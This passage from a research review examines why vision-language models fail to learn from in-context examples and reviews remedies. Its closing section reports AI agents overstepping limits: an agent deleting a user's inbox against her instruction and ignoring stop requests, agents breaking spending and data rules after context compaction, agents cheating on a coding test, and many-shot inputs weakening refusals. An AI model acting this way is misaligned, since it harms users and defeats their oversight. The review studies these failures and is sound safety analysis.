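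Most models did about as well with black pictures as with real ones, whatever the number of demonstrations. The two InstructBLIP models did better with black pictures on two of the three datasets. When the pictures were removed altogether, Idefics2 before instruction tuning did much worse, perhaps because it had been trained on alternating pictures and text. The LLaVA models did better with captions alone.

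However, a model can easily do this task without the demonstration pictures. The caption of a very similar photograph is already close to a good answer, so even a model that used the pictures perfectly would gain little from them. Remapped labels are a fairer test, and Qwen2-VL-7B could not have reached 0.80 on them by ignoring the pictures.

dos Santos and colleagues also measured where attention went when five demonstrations preceded the query:

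| Model | Where attention went |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Interleave | Demonstration captions in the early and middle layers, hardly any on demonstration pictures |
| Idefics2 before instruction tuning | The query and the last few pictures early, then mainly captions |
| Idefics2 after instruction tuning | Hardly any in the middle of the input after the first layer |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Pictures in the early layers, demonstration captions ignored |
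| InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B | Pictures, with captions ignored |

They conclude that the models rely mainly on text, but two of the five show the opposite pattern. A better summary is that few of these models gave much attention to both the picture and its caption, and a model needs both to learn which word belongs to which kind of picture. The attention maps looked much the same when the pictures were black, which fits the scores, but a large attention weight does not prove that a token affected the answer.

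The same measurements include how widely each layer spreads its attention as demonstrations are added, so they could have tested dilution. The pattern across layers stayed about the same, but the charts rescale the values to a common range, which hides any overall increase in spread.

LLaVA-1.5 scored zero with eight or more demonstrations. dos Santos and colleagues attribute declines like this to training on single pictures with captions, because models trained on mixed sequences of pictures and text held steady or improved. A simpler explanation is that eight demonstrations overflow LLaVA-1.5's context window, as they do in LLaVA-Next. Shiono and colleagues, who trained models of the same design, list the same number of tokens per picture and the same maximum length. An overflow would also explain why LLaVA-1.5 did better when only the captions remained.

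Models' weak use of demonstration pictures is a good explanation for why they fail to learn from them, but a weaker one for why performance collapses on familiar labels. A model that ignored every demonstration picture could still look at the query picture and label a cat correctly, so something must also make models stop relying on the query picture.

### What visual training takes away

Developers usually build a vision-language model from a language model that already follows written instructions. They then train it further on questions about pictures, a step called visual instruction tuning. If those questions rarely specify the form of the answer, the model may become less reliable at following instructions that do.

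Shiono and colleagues used their tests with natural, neutral and reversed labels to measure this. They kept the image encoder and connector design of LLaVA-1.5-7B and replaced its language model with Llama 2-Chat 7B or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One version trained on the usual LLaVA dataset, in which they found no explicit format instructions. For the others they made four sets of 5,000 examples from the same photographs:

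| | Picture in the example | Caption in place of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Format instruction included | Set 1 | Set 2 |
| No format instruction | Set 3 | Set 4 |

Models trained with format instructions, such as a requirement to use lowercase letters or certain words, followed the test instructions more accurately than models trained without them. With Llama 2-Chat as the language model, scores fell after every kind of training except the one with captions and format instructions. The usual LLaVA data caused a marked decline.

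The design helps separate the effect of missing format instructions from the effect of training on pictures. Training without format instructions did harm even when the examples contained no pictures, so part of the loss is unrelated to vision. But the version trained on pictures with format instructions also declined, while its text-only counterpart did not. Adding format instructions therefore recovered only some of the lost ability in the vision-language models.

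Flaws in the training data may have limited the recovery, because some examples taught the model to disobey its instructions. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and in a manual check of 100 examples, only 83 followed their own format instruction.

The study shows that a vision-language model can start a long conversation already worse at following written rules than the language model it was built on. Both the training and the text-only test used short inputs, so the study doesn't show that this ability weakens further as the input grows. Running the same trained versions with 0 to 16 picture demonstrations would show whether the ones that follow written rules poorly are also the ones that copy.

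Instruction tuning can also change how a model uses demonstrations. dos Santos and colleagues compared Idefics2 before and after this training. The tuned version wrote much better captions with no demonstrations, but with many demonstrations it scored about 20 points lower than the untuned one. Its attention had shifted away from the middle of the input, where most of the demonstrations were.

This before-and-after comparison comes closer than anything in Rostami's study to testing whether post-training determines which models collapse. It supports the general idea that such training changes how a model treats examples. But the tuned Idefics2 made less use of the demonstrations and did not collapse, much like the models in Rostami's panel that kept their accuracy but could not learn new words.

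### Can the model connect pictures with labels?

To learn that "blorp" means cat, a model has to connect the word with the picture beside it, recognise that the query resembles that picture, and give the word as its answer. Rostami argues that the collapse happens because the model fails to connect pictures and labels, and that the fault is in the connector and the early and middle layers of the language model. Rostami bases this on an experiment that adds a small amount of trainable capacity to one part of Qwen2-VL-2B at a time.

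The added part is an adapter. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, this kind of adapter learns two thin matrices of 8,000 numbers each, and the model adds their product to the original million weights, which stay frozen. Rostami trained each adapter for 150 steps. Each step used one new prompt with eight demonstrations of shapes under remapped labels. The table shows accuracy with remapped labels at $K = 16$, where chance is 0.25. The CIFAR-4 column comes from the same procedure on photographs.

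| Place of the adapter | Shapes | CIFAR-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Connector | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Early third of the language model | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Middle third | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Late third | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| All layers | 0.94 | 0.65 |

The adapter's position matters a great deal in this model. The best-known result, the rise from 0.39 to 0.91, comes from an adapter in the connector, but the early and late adapters are the pair of nearly equal size, modifying 70 and 63 weight matrices. Their scores on shapes differ by 0.88, with margins of error of only about 0.05, so neither size nor chance explains the gap. Rostami also reports that the adapters in the connector and early layers brought accuracy on shapes with true labels back to about 0.99.

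The success of early adapters doesn't settle where the original fault was. An early adapter changes what every later layer receives, and those layers can build on the change. A late adapter has only the last third of the network to work with, which may be too little for a task with several steps. Early adapters might therefore do better even if nothing in the early layers was broken. Training the same adapters on another new skill of similar difficulty would test this. If early adapters did better there too, their success in this experiment would be weak evidence about what caused the collapse.

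The connector result is also hard to reconcile with Rostami's explanation. The connector in Qwen2-VL converts small groups of image patches and never receives the labels, so an adapter there cannot connect a picture with a word. The frozen language model must have done that itself once the adapter made the visual tokens more useful. The adapter needed only 150 training prompts, which also suggests that the ability was nearly in place. On this reading, the language model could already connect pictures and labels, but the original visual tokens made it hard.

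Several other results count against a single site:

- An adapter on the connector, early and middle layers together scored 0.99 on shapes. Leaving out the connector gave 1.00, so a repair can use the connector but doesn't need it.
- The adapters hardly helped at $K = 1$. The connector adapter scored 0.28 there with remapped labels, against 0.25 without an adapter, although a perfect learner that knew the four words could reach 0.50. Yet with true labels, $K = 1$ is where most of the damage occurs.
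- Rostami tried to cause a collapse in a robust model by training an adapter in the same region, and the effect was weak and diffuse.
- In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the late adapter reached 0.59 on CIFAR-4, well above that model's 0.38 without an adapter. The middle one did best, at 0.77.

A third model, InternVL3-2B, does support the ordering. It scored 0.73 with a middle adapter and 0.19 with a late one, though Rostami used a larger adapter and describes the results as noisy.

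### Two descriptions of the training target

The paper is inconsistent about what the adapters were trained to output. Its equations and algorithm use the arbitrary word for the query as the target, such as "blorp" for a cat. But in its description of the experiment, only the demonstrations use arbitrary words, and the target is the true class name, "cat".

The adapter has to use the demonstrations if the target is the arbitrary word, but if the target is the true name, it can succeed by ignoring them and naming the picture, which Qwen2-VL-2B could already do. A model that learned to do this perfectly would score zero on the remapped test.

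The early adapter's score of 0.96 makes sense only if the arbitrary words were the target. The late adapter's score of 0.08 is harder to interpret. Rostami says that this adapter strengthened the habit of copying the most recent label, but copying would be right about a quarter of the time. In a second experiment, on shapes, a late adapter scored 0.00. A model would get that score if it gave the true names or if it produced malformed output.

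The adapters presumably all had the same training procedure, so the late one is unlikely to have had a different target. But its score could mean either that the late layers cannot support this kind of learning or just that 150 steps of training there damaged the model's output. Smaller late adapters give some support to the second explanation. One that modified only the attention part of each layer scored 0.28, and one that modified only the other part scored 0.22, both close to chance. Reading a few dozen of the late adapter's outputs would probably show which explanation is right, and Rostami has released the code.

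The remapped labels are defined as a fixed assignment of words to classes. If this means that "blorp" named the same shape in every training prompt, an adapter could have memorised the pair without using the demonstrations. This is unlikely, because the early and connector adapters scored 0.12 and 0.18 on shapes with no demonstrations, and accuracy rose with $K$.

### The same puzzle in words and in pictures

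If the visual tokens are the problem, a model should learn better from the same examples in words. Yu Wang and Sharon Li tested this in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, using the odd-one-out task. Each puzzle has one item with an unusual shape and another with an unusual colour, and only the demonstrations show whether shape or colour decides the answer. The items appear either in a picture or in a sentence describing them.

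| Model | Words, $K = 0$ | Pictures, $K = 0$ | Words, $K = 4$ | Pictures, $K = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 45.2% | 88.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0% | 43.6% | 80.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 49.4% | 44.6% | 91.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 50.0% | 48.0% | 89.7% | 78.8% |

With no demonstrations, a model that spots both odd items still has to guess which one counts, so it should score about 50%. The models came close to that with both pictures and words, so trouble perceiving the pictures is not the main difficulty. Four demonstrations then helped much more with words than with pictures. The gap ranges from 4 points in the larger Qwen model to 25 in the smaller one.

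The model made two kinds of error more often with pictures. Sometimes it answered about colour when the demonstrations called for shape, or the reverse. Other times it chose the right property but named the wrong item, which does not count as losing the task. Pictures also take more tokens than a short sentence, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of vision from that of length, though four small puzzles are a short input by current standards.

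Wang and Li then traced the attention from each demonstration's label to its picture. In the middle layers, the label tokens attended strongly to the item that justified the label, even when the model went on to get the query wrong. So these models did connect demonstration labels with the right part of the picture, which is the step Rostami believes fails.

The problem seems to arise later. In the middle layers, the last token of the query, from which the model produces its answer, barely attended to the demonstration labels. It attended to them only in the late layers, by which point the link between label and picture had become less precise. Wang and Li conclude that the models infer the rule from the demonstrations but don't reliably apply it to the query.

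To test whether this attention matters, they replaced it with equal weights on all image tokens. On a similar set of puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 69.1% to 45.4%, about its score without demonstrations. This suggests that the benefit of demonstrations depends on attention to the right part of the picture. But equal weights may also have made the query picture unreadable. Gemma-3 27B fell to zero, far below the 48.0% it had scored without demonstrations, so in that model the change clearly impaired more than the use of demonstrations.

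A second intervention pushed the query's late attention towards the parts of the demonstration pictures that the labels had picked out earlier. This raised accuracy by about one point at most, though it should have closed much of the gap between words and pictures if missing attention to those parts were the main cause. The method is crude, so its small effect doesn't rule the explanation out, but there is better evidence that the attention pattern exists than that it causes the gap.

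Both accounts may be right, but about different models. Rostami's adapter results come mainly from a model with 2 billion parameters that cannot learn remapped labels. Wang and Li studied models with 7 billion or more, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can. A small model might fail to connect pictures with labels, while a larger one might connect them but use the connection unreliably. Measuring the same attention pattern in Qwen2-VL-2B would test this. If its labels also attend to the right objects, its failure must have another cause.

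### Which cause fits which failure?

Each explanation predicts what happens when a tester changes one part of the input. The table pairs the main failures with the cause that currently fits best.

| Failure | Best-fitting cause | What should happen if that is right |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the last label after one short example | The label draws attention away from the instruction and the query | Copying continues when the demonstration picture is black |
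| Produces more malformed text as the input grows | The length or the position numbers go beyond what the model trained on | Smaller pictures prevent it at the same $K$ |
| Cannot learn remapped labels | Visual tokens in a form that is hard to use, or a rule that does not reach the query | The model learns the same task when words replace the pictures |
| Breaks format rules in short inputs | Visual training with few format instructions | The original language model obeys the same rules |
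| Forgets early rules in a long session | Dilution of attention, or distance from the rule | Irrelevant filler does as much harm as real turns of the same length |

The third row has the most direct evidence, because Wang and Li ran that comparison in four models, though not in the small ones that fail completely. The fourth is also supported by a direct comparison. The explanation for copying is the least certain. It is based on the timing of the fall and a known preference for recent answers, and nobody in these studies changed the attention to the label to check whether the copying stopped.

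More than one cause can affect the same model. For example, SmolVLM-500M might produce malformed text because its input is long, and also fail to learn new labels because it cannot use the pictures. A longer context window would then fix only the first problem.

All of these tests except the comparison with the original language model need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they would work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are not public. To investigate its drop on CIFAR-4, a tester could first read the wrong answers and then repeat the run with the demonstration pictures replaced by black images.

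## What reduces the failures?

When demonstrations lower a model's accuracy on a task it can already do, the simplest remedy is to remove them. That doesn't work if only the demonstrations define the task, or if the failure comes from a long document or dialogue. Other remedies edit the input, which any user can do, or change the model's internal states or weights, which takes an open model or the developer's help.

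### Repeating the instruction

The remedy that takes the least extra compute is to put a copy of every instruction that still applies at the end of the input, next to the query. This adds only as many tokens as the instructions contain, often fewer than one picture takes up. The best evidence comes from the *MMMT-IF* test, where repeating the instructions raised compliance by 20 to 27 points in three commercial models.

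The position of the second copy, or having all the rules in one list, is a more likely reason for so large a gain than having two copies. In the earlier attention formula, with 100,000 other tokens and $d = 5$, a second copy of a 50-token instruction raises its share of attention only from 0.07 to 0.13.

It is less clear that repeating the instruction stops a model from copying labels. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Make LVLMs Focus*, put a general instruction before eight demonstrations, telling the model to study them and apply what it had learned. Average accuracy across four open models rose by only 0.27 points. But this instruction came at the start and didn't name the task, so the result is weak evidence about a specific instruction beside the query. A direct test would be to add "name the object in the last picture" after the final demonstration in Rostami's prompts and see whether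 the copy rate falls.

### Removing distractors

Ge and colleagues built a test that shows how much performance a model could recover if a perfect filter removed the irrelevant images. They made long versions of 17 sets of questions about pictures and documents by mixing in images from other questions. They also made the questions more specific, for instance by naming the relevant page. GPT-4o still did notably worse on the long versions, so removing the extra images would have helped it.

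A real filter sometimes discards the image that contains the answer. Suppose a model scores 60% with 32 images and gains 6 points each time the number of images halves, following the logarithmic pattern that Sharma and colleagues found. With four images it would score 78%. If the filter keeps the image with the answer with probability $q$, and the model always fails without it, accuracy after filtering is $0.78q$. The filter therefore raises accuracy only if $q$ is above 0.60/0.78, or about 77%.

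Filtering helps when a model searches badly or answers about the wrong item, but not when it copies the label of a relevant demonstration.

### Knowing when to stop adding demonstrations

Rostami proposes using the copy rate to decide how many demonstrations to include. The user measures it on a small set of queries at several values of $K$, sets a limit $\tau$, and chooses

$$K^* = \max\{K : r(K) \le \tau\}.$$

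Suppose a four-way task gives these invented copy rates:

| $K$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy rate | 0 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

With a copy rate limit of 0.35, the rule gives $K = 8$. With a limit of 0.20, it gives $K = 0$, but that limit is too strict because even perfect sorting would result in a copy rate of 0.25.

The limit therefore has to allow for the class balance. If class $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of both the queries and the demonstrations, a perfect model has an expected copy rate of

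$$\sum_c p_c^2.$$

If one class makes up 70% of the pictures and the other three make up 10% each, the sum of the squared shares is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, so a copy rate of 0.52 is no cause for concern.

The limit must also allow for sampling error. With four equal classes, the 95% margin around 0.25 is about 0.17 for 25 queries and 0.08 for 100, which suggests limits of 0.42 and 0.33. The difference matters for Qwen2-VL-2B, whose copy rate on CIFAR-4 was 0.83 after one demonstration but about 0.35 to 0.42 from $K = 2$ on. A limit of 0.42 could accept $K = 16$, where accuracy was 0.44. A limit of 0.33 would reject every prompt with demonstrations, so the user would go back to $K = 0$, where accuracy was 0.94.

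Rostami describes the rule as stopping before copying begins, but the formula picks the largest acceptable $K$ even if a smaller one exceeded the limit. In the same example, stopping at the first violation would have been safer.

The rule also misses malformed outputs, since they can't match a label. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B would easily pass it once more than 90% of its answers were malformed. Anyone with enough labelled pictures for a many-shot prompt can avoid both problems by holding some back and measuring accuracy on them. The copy rate is more useful for monitoring new queries whose correct answers are unknown.

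Rostami reports only one test of the rule, in which it scored 0.21 on CIFAR-4, slightly below chance. The test used remapped labels, which a model can't learn without demonstrations, so stopping early could not have helped. With true labels, stopping early could have preserved the model's original accuracy, but Rostami does not report that case.

### Adding reasoning to the demonstrations

Another idea is to show the model how to reach each answer. Huang, Zhu and colleagues first had the model write out its reasoning for every demonstration, then put the reasoning and the answer into the prompt in the format the model had learned in training. This requires one extra generation per demonstration and makes the prompt longer.

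Models trained to reason before answering usually did better when the demonstrations included reasoning than when they gave bare answers. The largest gain was on M³CoT, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. With eight demonstrations, LLaVA-CoT scored 42.3% with bare answers and 51.0% with reasoning. It scored 56.3% with no demonstrations, so including reasoning recovered only part of the accuracy lost by adding demonstrations.

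On three datasets, Gemini 2.0 Flash's best score with demonstrations was 1 to 3 points higher than its score when reasoning without them, and on two others it was about 1 point lower. Even these small gains are somewhat overstated, because each best score is the highest across four values of $K$.

Poor reasoning in the demonstrations doesn't seem to explain this. Huang, Zhu and colleagues tested two open models by removing demonstrations in which the model had reached the wrong answer, supplying correct explanations, or doing both. Scores changed by less than 2.5 points, in no consistent direction. So written reasoning can keep demonstrations from displacing a trained answer format, but there is little evidence that these models learned a better method from it.

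### Replacing demonstrations with stored internal states

The next remedy keeps the demonstrations' effect while removing them from the input. Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, do this by averaging a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model 100 times, each time with four different demonstrations and a query. At the last token of the input, record the output of every attention head and average it over the runs.
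2. Choose which heads to change. The program tries different selections, replaces the outputs of the selected heads with their averages, and favours selections that make the correct answers to 100 other examples more likely.
3. For a new query, leave out the demonstrations and replace the outputs of the chosen heads with the stored averages.

If $z_l(I_t)$ is the output of head $l$ on input $I_t$, the stored value is

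$$\mu_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_l(I_t),$$

with $T = 100$ here. The averages draw on 400 demonstrations. In Qwen-VL-7B, which uses 256 tokens per image, 400 images would take 102,400 tokens, far more than its window of 8,192.

These are the scores on VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from people with impaired vision:

| Model | $K = 0$ | $K = 4$ | $K = 8$ | Task vector, no demonstrations in the input |
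|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | 35.2 | 42.0 | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| Idefics2-8B | 31.3 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 52.5 |
| VILA-1.5-8B | 28.0 | 39.3 | 44.2 | 55.2 |
| MANTIS-LLaMA3-8B | 36.3 | 26.4 | 27.5 | 51.0 |

MANTIS is the most relevant case, because ordinary demonstrations lowered the score by about 10 points while the task vector raised it by about 15. The demonstrations evidently contained useful information that the model couldn't use when they were in the input. Averaging may also weaken copying, since the recorded runs end with different demonstrations and no single recent answer dominates. Huang, Mitra and colleagues did not measure copying, so this is only a possible explanation.

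The gains were much smaller on OK-VQA, at 1 to 8 points over using no demonstrations. The comparison with eight demonstrations is also uneven, because the task vector uses 500 labelled examples in total.

Once the vector had been computed, a hundred runs of VILA-1.5-8B took 1.9 minutes with it, compared with 3.1 minutes with eight demonstrations in the input. But each task needs its own averages, and users of closed models can't use the method because it requires access to the model's internals.

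Rostami tried a simpler version on Qwen2-VL-2B, adding an averaged change to its early or middle layers. Accuracy with remapped labels on CIFAR-4 was 0.29, close to chance. Rostami argues that a stored state can only reproduce what the model already does with demonstrations, and Qwen2-VL-2B could not learn the new labels from them. That is plausible, but the result doesn't show that the full method would fail on this model, because Rostami's version left out the step that uses correct answers to choose the heads.

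### Redirecting attention

Li and colleagues keep the demonstrations but change how much attention each part receives. They first compared two open models' correct and incorrect answers when given three demonstrations. For correct answers, the models' early layers attended more to the relevant parts of the demonstration images, and the demonstration matching the query had more influence in the middle layers. Both patterns were weaker for demonstrations near the start.

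The method strengthens both patterns without training. In two early layers, it finds the image tokens that gain attention as the model reads a demonstration's question and answer, and raises the attention scores of the top 20%. In the middle layers, it selects the heads in which the query attends most to the demonstrations, and raises attention scores more for demonstrations that resemble the query.

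The method also favours earlier demonstrations. It multiplies the increase for demonstration $i$ out of $n$ by

$$\frac{n - i + 1}{n}.$$

With eight demonstrations, this factor is 1 for the first and 1/8 for the last. In the early layers, the method adds 1 to the score of the most relevant image token in the first demonstration, which multiplies the token's weight by $e \approx 2.7$ before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. For the most relevant image token in the last demonstration, the multiplier is only $e^{1/8} \approx 1.13$. The larger boost to early demonstrations works against the preference for recent ones that may cause copying, although Li and colleagues don't report copy rates.

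According to the text, the early layers also strengthen the query picture, but the query has index $n + 1$, so the printed factor is 0. The discrepancy matters because a model that copies labels is neglecting the query picture.

Across seven datasets, with eight demonstrations, average accuracy rose in all four models:

| Model | Unchanged | With modified attention |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 47.95 | 50.30 |
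| Idefics2-8B | 49.16 | 51.89 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 65.33 | 68.94 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.85 | 73.00 |

The average gain was 3 points, and it grew as the number of demonstrations increased from $K = 2$ to $K = 16$. Wang and Li gained only 1 point by increasing attention to parts of the demonstration pictures. But the main comparison doesn't include scores without demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether these models would have done better with none. A 3-point gain would also be far too small to reverse a collapse like Qwen2-VL-2B's.

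### Training a small adapter once

Changing the model's weights produces the largest reported recovery. Rostami used small adapters to look for the source of the fault, then tested whether a single adapter could help on tasks it wasn't trained on. This adapter covers the connector and the early and middle layers. It is trained only on computer-generated shapes with remapped labels, then applied to other pictures without further training.

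These are the accuracies with remapped labels at $K = 16$, before and after adding the adapter:

| Model | Shapes (trained) | CIFAR-4 (unseen) | Fashion-4 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.39 → 0.99 | 0.34 → 0.71 | 0.18 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.29 → 0.76 | 0.38 → 0.68 | 0.29 → 0.40 |
| InternVL3-2B | about 0.25 → 0.58 | 0.22 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.43 |

Qwen2-VL-2B improved on photographs and clothing, which is strong evidence that the adapter taught it more than the names of four shapes. The transfer was weaker in the other two models, and InternVL3-2B's score of 0.36 on CIFAR-4 is only slightly above chance. Each score comes from just 40 queries on each of three seeds.

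As a control, Rostami trained an adapter in the late layers only. It scored 0.00 on shapes, 0.31 on CIFAR-4 and 0.37 on Fashion-4. Rostami treats this as a complete failure, which is true of shapes, the trained task. On Fashion-4, though, the late adapter did better than the unchanged model, which scored 0.18. The adapter's location clearly matters, but the contrast between locations is less sharp on the unseen tasks than on shapes.

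Training the adapter takes little compute. It adds about 1% to the model's parameters, and Rostami's experiments of this kind each took less than an hour on one graphics card. A user who can run a larger model may not need the adapter, since Qwen2-VL-7B reached 0.80 on CIFAR-4 and 0.56 on Fashion-4 without one.

The transfer results cover only remapped labels, so they show that a model can gain the ability to learn new words, but not that the adapter prevents the loss of accuracy on ordinary names in unseen tasks. Testing the adapted Qwen2-VL-2B on CIFAR-4 with true labels would show whether it keeps its original accuracy of 0.94.

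Someone with access to the weights could also train the model on the demonstrations instead of putting them in the prompt. Huang, Mitra and colleagues did this with Qwen-VL-7B on VizWiz and raised its score from 35.2 to 62.0, well above the task vector's 45.6. But its score on OK-VQA dropped from 58.6 to 25.1, so training on one task can cause a larger loss on another than the demonstrations did.

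### Training for longer inputs

An adapter that teaches a model to use demonstrations won't necessarily help when the input exceeds the length the model trained on. For that, Ge and colleagues use *V2PE*, the method that makes position numbers rise more slowly across visual tokens. They trained InternVL2-2B on inputs of up to 256K tokens and tested whether it could find a picture in even longer ones:

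| Input length | Step of 1 per visual token | Step of 1/256 |
|---|---|---|
| 128K | 56.1 | 99.1 |
| 256K | 3.7 | 95.7 |
| 512K | 10.8 | 95.1 |
| 1M | 0.0 | 64.5 |

At 512K tokens, GPT-4o scored 58.6. The small model's advantage is narrow, however, because its training included many searches of the same kind.

Long training examples account for most of the improvement at moderate lengths. On a broader set of search tasks, the original InternVL2-2B averaged 21.0. Training on inputs of up to 32K tokens with ordinary position numbers raised this to 77.1, and adding *V2PE* raised it to 81.8. V2PE's numbering helps much more when the input is far longer than any in training.

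Very small steps lower scores on short inputs. For the version trained up to 32K tokens, changing the step from 1 to 1/256 lowered the score on document questions from 84.9 to 81.6. Since the model trains with many steps, a user can choose a larger one for short inputs. Reducing the number of visual tokens also makes room for more pictures, but accuracy dropped quickly once Ge and colleagues cut the tokens by a factor of 16 or more.

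The closest remedy for broken format rules is to add explicit format instructions to the training data. When Shiono and colleagues tested this, it recovered part of the lost ability on short inputs.

### Which remedies work on commercial models?

The remedies with the largest gains have the narrowest range of tested models:

| Remedy | What the user must be able to change | Failure it addresses | Models in the tests |
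|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the instruction | Input | Forgotten standing rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Remove distractors | Input | Failed searches, answers to the wrong item | GPT-4o and a 2B open model |
| Stop at a copy-rate limit | Input | Copied labels | Qwen2-VL-2B |
| Add reasoning to demonstrations | Input | Lost reasoning format | Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models |
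| Task vectors | Activations | Demonstrations that do not fit or do harm | Open models of 7B to 8B |
| Modified attention | Activations | Poor use of demonstrations | Open models of 7B to 8B |
| Transferable adapter | Weights | Failure to learn new labels | Open models of 2B to 3B |
| *V2PE* | Weights | Inputs beyond the training length | One 2B open model |

None of the commercial models in these tests is current in October 2026. Repeating an instruction takes so little effort that it is still worth trying, but how much it helps newer models is unknown.

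None of these remedies was applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the commercial model that seemed to collapse in Rostami's study. Only Anthropic could change its activations or weights. A user who saw the same drop on familiar labels could still remove the demonstrations, which would return the model to the 0.88 it scored without them.

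## When does losing the instruction create a safety risk?

Losing an instruction is most dangerous when the model's other abilities remain intact. If the output turns into noise, the user sees that something is wrong and the work stops. But if the model loses only a safety limit, it keeps working with the same skill and tools, and its output may look normal.

That is one of three routes to harm. In the second, examples or earlier turns in the input can outweigh the model's training to refuse harmful requests. In the third, someone asks an ordinary question, and the model gives a confident wrong answer in a setting where errors are harmful.

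### A limit drops out while the task continues

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. In posts that Willison (2026) quotes, she described watching it quickly delete her inbox anyway. She messaged it several times to stop, but couldn't halt it from her phone and ran to the computer that hosted it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

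Yue blamed compaction, in which the software around an agent replaces older history with a summary to free up space in the context window. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost the instruction in the process. This is her own diagnosis, and it doesn't explain everything. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files and thought she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent ignored her messages to stop, since those were recent. Perhaps it didn't read new messages until it had finished a run of commands. None of these accounts mentions images.

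A limit lost during compaction is no longer in the input, so the model cannot attend to it. The problem still matters for visual inputs because images fill the context window quickly. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report that agent software usually compacts the context when the window is 90 to 95% full. An agent that adds a full-screen screenshot at every step would reach that point in a 128K window after about 45 steps.

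*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment modelled on Yue's case. The agent obeyed "don't act until I tell you to" at first. The summary then left out that instruction and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often compaction leads to a forbidden action. Each test session states a rule, adds a stretch of ordinary work, and ends with a request that would break the rule. A program checks the agent's last tool call, so the result doesn't depend on a model judge. Chen ran 27 sessions per condition with each of seven models:

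| Condition | Sessions in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Rule still in view | 0% |
| History compacted once | 30% |
| No rule stated | 47% |

One compaction therefore undid nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect. Violation rates ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

Chen's results are good evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of sessions when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Chen also argues that length did not cause the violations, because GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. But that is only about as long as two screenshots, so it is weak evidence about a history of 100,000 tokens.

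The type of rule mattered as much as the model. These are the increases in violations after compaction for six of the nine rules:

| Rule | Increase in violations, in points |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | 62 |
| Buy nothing above $100 | 43 |
| Do not delete production data | 14 |
| Do not disclose a customer's social security number | 0 |
| Do not switch off audit logging | 0 |

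Each figure comes from 21 sessions per condition, so the 14-point rise is only three more violations, but the pattern is clear. Models mostly keep refusing actions they were trained to refuse, even without a written rule. A company's spending limit, however, exists only in the input. The same was true of Yue's instruction, since deleting email is a normal job for an assistant and only her words forbade it.

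Salle and colleagues studied 44 real coding-agent sessions with at least one compaction and found 269 constraints that users had stated beforehand. The resulting summaries kept 81% of them. They omitted 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of the prohibitions, which told the agent what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that the agent can recover a requirement from the files it has already written, whereas a prohibition is usually recorded only in the conversation.

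Agents can lose a limit without violating it, and some violations have other causes. Salle and colleagues also ran agents on ProgramBench, a software-building test with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the rules and the tenth left out about two. But the agents that cheated started cheating before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

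Estimates of how many limits survive also vary. About 63% of the prohibitions survived in the real coding sessions, while *Lost in Context Compaction* reports at most 28.6% for side constraints on one of its test sets. The first figure covers limits that users happened to state and the second covers limits that researchers inserted, so a user can't use either one to predict how a particular agent will behave.

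Chen's remedy is to copy each rule word for word into the input after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models and took about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents refuse too much, since three models completed 99% of a set of permitted actions with the copied rule in the input. The method works only if someone has stated the rule plainly enough to copy.

Limits can also weaken while they are still in the input. *MMMT-IF* showed this for format rules, and *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports it for prohibitions. In a Mistral model, compliance with one prohibition fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25, while two required actions stayed at 100%. Three of the model's four other prohibitions still held at least 87% of the time at turn 25, so the title is broader than these figures support. The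 difference may arise because performing a required action leaves an example in the history for the model to imitate, while obeying a prohibition does not.

### Earlier turns that outweigh a refusal

In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that many examples of bad behaviour in a text-only input can weaken a model's refusals (cited in *SafeMT* by Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025). *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that safety behaviour in language-model agents also becomes inconsistent as the input gets longer.

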